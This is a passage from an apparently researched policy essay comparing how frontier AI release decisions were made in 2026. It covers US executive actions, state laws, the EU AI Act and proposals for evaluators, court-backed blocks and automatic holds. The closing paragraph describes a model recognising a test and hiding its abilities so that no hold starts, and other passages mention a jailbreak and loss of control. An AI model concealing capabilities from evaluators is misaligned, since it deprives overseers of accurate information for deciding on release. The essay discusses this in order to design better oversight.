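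Neither state can block a model under these laws. A $1 million fine is small for a company that earns billions, so the main penalty is probably embarrassment. But legislators debated both laws in public, and anyone can read them.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to override or penalise state AI rules that he considered burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected the states to challenge any concrete steps. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress from June 2026 that would create federal rules and suspend some state laws for a time. That exchange could be worthwhile if the federal rules were stronger, but an executive order alone offers the public nothing in return for the state laws it targets.

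Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These could matter more than any bill in the short run, because a committee can demand the framework's seven pages without the president's signature. The election is weaker evidence that voters judged the year's decisions. According to the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and voters had not seen the framework.

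### What the European Union's law allows

The European Union's AI Act is a clearer case of a parliament delegating power over AI by law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

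The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can now use these powers:

- It can demand documents, and examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
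- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides what to do. The Commission must hear the developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Either the European Parliament or the national governments can block the Commission's changes to the computing threshold, and Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

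The EU AI Act has gaps. Developers don't need approval before a release, so the European Commission might act too late to stop a model whose weights are public. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Work on a model before it goes on the market is largely outside the law, and the EU can't stop a company from training one in California. Europe's legislators decided who may intervene but left most decisions about which systemic risks are acceptable to the developers, who set their own criteria under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act.

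### The decisions compared

| Decision | Who decided | Time taken | Reasons published | Who could object | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the pause promise, February | Anthropic's executives, with its board's approval | Not public | By the company | Staff and critics, without power to stop it | Public criticism |
| Order on voluntary testing, 2 June | The president | 12 days from the postponed signing | Text public, test classified | Industry leaders, privately | The framework |
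| Withdrawal of two models, 12 June | Commerce Department | Hours to impose, 18 days to lift | None in detail | Anthropic | 19 days offline, then new conditions |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | 12 days | A general explanation by OpenAI | OpenAI | Broad release in July |
| Testing framework, 31 July | White House and agencies | 59 days | None | Invited companies | Reviews of up to 30 days |
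| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic's and OpenAI's officers | Not public | In Amodei's essay | Anyone, but only as a critic | Promised access for outsiders |
| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and six companies | Not public | Text public | Nobody outside had a formal role | Promised audits |
| State transparency laws | State legislatures | Less than a year in California | Yes | Residents and companies | Duties to report, and fines |
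| EU enforcement powers, 2 August | Parliament and governments, then the Commission | Over five years | Yes | Developers, and firms that build on their models | Fines and possible recalls |

Bovens's conditions give a different ordering. The rows about the companies, the states and the EU judge how far AI companies are accountable, while the row about federal decisions judges the officials:

| Decision | Forum answerable to the public | Information | Debate | Consequences |
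|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause promise and embedded evaluators | None | Partly | No duty to answer | Reputation only |
| Withdrawal, GPT-5.6 request and framework | Congress | Withheld | Letters from senators | Possible |
| White House accord | None with a formal role | Controls described, findings private | No | Reputation only |
| State laws | State officials | Yes, in part | Limited | Modest fines |
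| EU Act | The Commission, under Parliament | Yes, on demand | Yes | Fines and recalls |

Anthropic published its objections to the June order immediately, while the Commerce Department did not disclose its reasons. But people who found Anthropic's statement unconvincing could do nothing about the company's decisions, whereas Congress can summon a commerce secretary and voters can replace a president. The government's decisions fall short mainly because it withholds information, which Congress or a court could still force it to release. Better disclosure alone would not make the companies accountable, because there is no public forum where their decisions can be challenged.

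Only the EU's arrangement comes close to meeting all the conditions, and it took years to build. The state laws meet them more weakly. Neither played a visible role in the year's two best-known interventions, over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which officials and companies settled in days or weeks.

### Judging a partly secret record

In the June withdrawal, Commerce stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users in an evening, which weakens the common claim that governments are too slow to control AI. It acted this quickly partly because it skipped steps that make a decision open to challenge, such as stating a detailed reason. A law could let officials act just as quickly and require them to give reasons within a few days, so the events of 2026 are not evidence that quick action requires secrecy.

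The way the withdrawal ended is weak evidence of whether it was right. The government lifted it after 18 days, once Anthropic had tightened its filters and accepted conditions. That would be likely if the jailbreak was serious and the new filters fixed it, but also if the danger was minor and officials wanted to end the withdrawal without losing face. The letter, the report of the jailbreak, and results for other companies' models on the same test would be much better evidence.

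No outsider knows how many such decisions there were. Fable 5 is famous because people were using it when it disappeared. If officials persuaded a company to delay an unannounced model, there may be no trace. The 28 messages about trusted partners, which cover twelve weeks, show that partners were still being cleared well after GPT-5.6 went on general release. Several messages could concern the same model, so they can't be used to count the models affected.

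The arrangement also cannot be separated from the people running it, because one administration made all the federal decisions, and it had a long-standing quarrel with one of the main companies. Another president might use the same unpublished framework fairly, or far worse, depending on how hostile they were. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, as saying that the administration's missteps on AI policy over the past two years illustrate "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Tech Policy Press accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, but raises the concern that a process built on White House discretion will become permanent.

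Most of what the public knows about these decisions came from someone with a reason to disclose it. Anthropic described the June letter because the company objected to it, company employees went to Axios because they were worried, and Protect Democracy obtained a list of documents by suing. A secret agreement that suited both the government and the company would have had no such source. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said "we wouldn't know" about dangerous abilities that companies might be testing and governments using.

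## Proposals for sharing the decision

Company officers and executive-branch officials made the best-known scaling decisions of 2026 between them, mostly in private. Several proposals would divide up these decisions. Any such design has to assign four jobs: setting the risk limit, finding out whether a model exceeds it, stopping the model, and reviewing the decision to stop it.

Two of the most detailed designs come from AI companies. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of legal provisions, alongside Amodei's June essay. Two days after that, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The framework already contained safeguards against unexplained orders like this one.

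### Setting the limit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer than any other bill to writing a risk limit into law. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

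A rule like this would at least make legislators choose a principle in public. But someone still has to do the weighing, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about how much weight to give a catastrophe.

The rule also ignores the option of waiting. Suppose that a model's total benefits are worth 20, a catastrophe would cost 200, and the chance of one is 2% now or 1% after another year of safety work. The expected loss from release now is 4, so the model passes easily. If the year's delay would cost only 1, though, waiting would avoid an expected loss of 2, and releasing the model now would still be a mistake. (The figures are invented.)

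Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act if a company's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The proposal gives no numerical threshold, so evaluators would set the limit in practice by deciding what counts as significant. Tucker would probably object, since his conditions keep big choices about values away from unelected experts.

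OpenAI would leave even more to the developer, who would have to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement, in the same document, that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

The council of 100 citizens in the Tech Policy Press proposal could help with this job, but somebody else would still have to test the models and stop them.

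### Finding the facts

Outside testing of the most capable models is widely accepted, but people disagree over who should choose and pay the testers. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and publish a review in which it could disagree with the company. The evaluator would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the company.

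Anthropic admits that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. Suppose that five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A company that tries all five and uses the most favourable result has a 67% chance of a pass. If an official picks one at random, the chance stays at 20%. The framework suggests rating evaluators and assigning highly rated ones at random, at least in important cases.

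A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, was much looser. It would require evaluators only to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

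The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department license the assessors and check their independence from the industry. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a reason to be careful, but the penalty comes late and catastrophes are rare, so a careless assessor could work for years without losing its licence. Some might protect themselves by recommending a long list of fixes for every model.

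Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. They judge a supervisor's independence by who can fire the supervisor and "who pays the pension". They note that the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions to audit it, and that both firms collapsed.

They also give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing check its own plane, and two crashes killed 346 people. This is awkward for Amodei, who wants AI regulation to resemble the FAA's work. He would let either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection do the testing, and the 737 MAX is a reason to care a great deal about how thorough that inspection is.

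OpenAI proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. If the centre missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. A government that did not want to delay a popular product could therefore keep the centre short of staff.

Senators are negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that they disagree over who runs the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts.

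### Stopping a model

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the developer alone would decide whether to go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls Anthropic's framework sharply different because it would let the government block or reverse a release.

Amodei's June essay limits that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's framework offers legislators several safeguards to choose from:

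- The agency has to sue, and a court decides whether to impose the remedy. In an emergency the agency could act at once, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- The agency can act only on listed failings, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own view of the danger.
- Officials hold all models of similar ability to the same standard, and a developer can get a fast court review.

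Each safeguard has a drawback. For example, government scientists might learn from secret intelligence that a terrorist group has found a way to use a model, and that the evaluator missed it. An agency that cannot act on its own assessment would then have to look for some other failing in the evaluation, such as too little time.

The leaked draft chose the more restrictive options. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The imminence requirement could be a serious obstacle, because a judge might well not consider a one in ten thousand chance of a million deaths imminent, even though it amounts to 100 expected deaths. No other department or official could suspend a model, so the draft would have ruled out an order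 like the one in June.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right if we count the government's power to act through export controls. But officials can use that power without giving public reasons, which a court case would force them to do.

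Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some newer ideas (full reply in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The draft was still weaker than the framework. It dropped automated research as a ground for blocking a model. It would also have overridden some state laws, a step the framework accepted only in return for a rigorous federal regime. In December Amodei conceded that this clause was too broad and that the text should not have looked like a complete bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026).

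Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting without a law, by having a company sign a contract with an outside supervisor. The supervisor could stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated capability, or the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. Concerns would go to a named senior person in the company, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

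Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight will eventually need a law, because a company can withdraw from a contract or move its work somewhere the contract does not reach. They also suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, which would help with the stag-hunt problem that Landemore and Tang describe.

The main designs divide the four jobs like this:

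| Design | Sets the limit | Finds the facts | Can stop a model | Reviews the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | The developer | CAISI and certified assessors | Only the developer | Nobody, as there is no outside stop |
| Anthropic, June | Mostly the evaluators | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Courts, quickly |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Congress, by the size of the harm | Evaluators on a Commerce register | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Higher courts |
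| Rosenbacke and colleagues, October | The contract, and later a law | A supervisor's team with employee access | The supervisor | An independent body |

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

A company can use a new model to help build the next one long before anyone outside can buy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore went further in November than he had in June, asking Congress for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules for pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that companies would have to assess a model each time they started training it or using it internally, and that the power to block would also cover internal training. The rules for pacing would stop the training or release of models whose safety had not improved in step with their abilities.

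Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve later ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from the race and from investors. During the wait, the company could still use the model for safety work.

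A wait delays progress by less than its length, because researchers carry on with the old model. If the wait lasts w days and the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/s).

If a model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. If a model makes research ten times as fast, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, as a speed limit should, but the delay can never be longer than the wait itself.

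The statistician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had already compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises Amodei's proposed speed to 85 and says he would rather stop the car. He illustrates the difference by assuming six more generations of models, in which case 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total, while 90-day waits could add almost a year and a half.

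The OpenAI incident also suggests that 14 days is too short, since the company's engineers took about two months to understand it. A 60-day wait might have been long enough.

Anthropic has made other sacrifices, postponing initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest and pausing general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work. The company's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed, though share prices move for many reasons.

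Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so outsiders have good reason to notice the difference. Only a law would stop the company from changing its mind or make its rivals wait too.

### Whether companies should write the rules

The communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should then police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has long made a similar argument about technology companies that write their own rules.

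The objection is strongest against arrangements with no public authority behind them, such as evaluators a company invites in or the Accord's auditors. It is weaker against Amodei's November outline, which proposes binding law. He had also written in June that neither governments nor companies could safely have sole control of very capable AI, and that each needed checks. Still, a company that drafts the law can shape it in small ways that few legislators notice, and the leaked draft shows how much a draft can differ from the principles its sponsor advertises.

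Rivals are also suspicious of Anthropic's proposal. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic for what she describes as Amodei's request to impose his own rules on every frontier company. Large companies can afford testing and paperwork more easily than small ones, but Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These thresholds would protect start-ups, but the rules could still suit Anthropic better than its large competitors.

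Other critics would enforce existing laws before passing new ones. US regulators announced in 2023 that laws on fraud, discrimination and unfair competition already applied to AI, and people who suffer harm can sue. Enforcing these laws requires no new agency, and courts are already bound by established rules.

But a lawsuit usually follows the harm, and the damages cannot exceed what the company can pay. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, the threat of lawsuits makes it take only a tenth of the loss into account. Amodei wants to keep companies fully liable and add regulation, and he thinks obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

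### A dangerous result ten days before release

Suppose that an evaluator finishes testing a model ten days before its planned release and finds that it gives beginners real help in making a dangerous virus. The company doubts the result and wants to go ahead. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have to go to court. Under the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the supervisor could stop the release directly. The timetable might look like this:

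| Days left | Leaked draft | Contract with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The evaluator completes its assessment | The supervisor's team completes its assessment and tells a named senior officer |
| 9 | The company asks for another test | The officer replies in writing |
| 7 | The evaluator must have told Commerce by now | The board votes to go ahead, and the supervisor imposes a short emergency stop |
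| 6 | Commerce scientists start checking the result | The company appeals to the independent body |
| 4 | Commerce asks a judge for an order | The body hears both sides |
| 2 | The judge hears both sides | The body extends the stop or lifts it, and records its reasons |
| 0 | The model goes out unless the judge has forbidden it | The model stays in unless the body has lifted the stop |

Only the evaluator's 72-hour reporting deadline comes from the draft, and the other times are guesses. The important difference is in the last row, where everybody is slow. In that case the company releases the model under the leaked draft but has to wait under the contract.

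Under the leaked draft, four things have to happen in time: the evaluator has to report, Commerce has to decide to act, its lawyers have to file a good case, and the judge has to grant an order. If each has an independent 85% chance, the chance that all four happen is about 52%. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would only recommend changes, and the company could publish its disagreement and release the model on schedule.

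The evaluator could delay the leaked draft's process at the start, because the 72 hours run from the day it completes the assessment. An evaluator whose next contract depends on the company might agree to one more test before calling the work complete. The company could also have allies in the government. Only the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, could ask the judge for an order.

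The supervisor in the contract is harder to ignore but also has weaknesses. The company helps write the list of what the supervisor can stop, so it could set the capability threshold for a stop just above its next model. The company could also end the contract. The supervisor's staff may hope to work for the company later, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before staff can make that move.

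Appeals would mostly serve the company. Under the leaked draft, the company could appeal an order and Commerce could appeal a refusal, but a worried member of the public could appeal neither. The contract gives the company a fast appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the supervisor's decisions not to act to be recorded and reviewed, which would at least show later whether the supervisor had ignored a warning.

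If the evaluator was wrong, the leaked draft does the company little harm, while an emergency stop could cost it weeks of sales and keep a useful product from patients or programmers. The better design therefore depends on whether the company can take the model back. If the model stays on the company's own servers, as Fable 5 did, a court could still have it switched off a week later, although that would not undo any help it had already given an attacker. If the company plans to publish the weights, an order that comes even a day after publication is useless, so the release should wait.

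### Deciding before the alarm

Much of the delay in the example comes from people arguing about how much danger is too much while the release date approaches. They could settle most of that argument months earlier. Stock exchanges do something similar, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. They fix in advance the fall in prices that will halt trading, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop the market.

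For AI, legislators would choose the risk limit, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly. An agency would then translate the limit into specific test results, with public comment, before it had any particular model in mind. When a model reached one of those results, a hold would start automatically. Like the 14-day suspension in Xiyue's example, it would end unless the agency publicly justified it to a judge. The emergency measures in Anthropic's framework would similarly lapse if no court upheld them.

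The automatic hold makes the arrangement fast, and the published limit, the stated reasons and the judge make it accountable. The arrangement also makes favouritism harder, because an official who wants to help a friendly company has to lift the hold openly. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can dismiss an official who refuses to lift a hold, but the public would at least know that somebody had intervened.

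Many of the holds would be mistakes. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Of 100 models, it would stop about 4 or 5 dangerous ones and 9 or 10 safe ones, so roughly two in three holds would be on safe models. The hold therefore has to be short, and the agency needs staff ready to run a second, better test straight away. Otherwise companies would have a strong case for scrapping the system.

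A review some months later could check what people did under pressure, and should cover holds, decisions to lift them, and warnings that nobody acted on. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such reviews to judge whether people disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not whether things turned out well. Surgeons judged only by their death rates can improve them by refusing the sickest patients, and an official judged only by accidents could likewise avoid them by blocking everything.

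Limits written in advance can become outdated. Amodei admits that Anthropic's voluntary rules sometimes led staff to spend most of their effort on requirements that turned out to matter little, while the rules omitted unexpected dangers. The agency would have to revise the tests at least once a year. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would let officials raise that threshold by regulation but has no explicit provision for lowering it. If more efficient training methods later produced dangerous models below the threshold, officials might have to ask Congress to change the law.

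A trigger based on test results would also fail to start a hold if the model recognised the test and hid what it could do. Legislators could partly allow for this by adding triggers that do not depend on the model's answers, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run or a serious incident during internal use. They could also make a hold start when an evaluator reports that it had too little time or access to finish the tests, so that a company could not avoid a hold by obstructing the evaluator.
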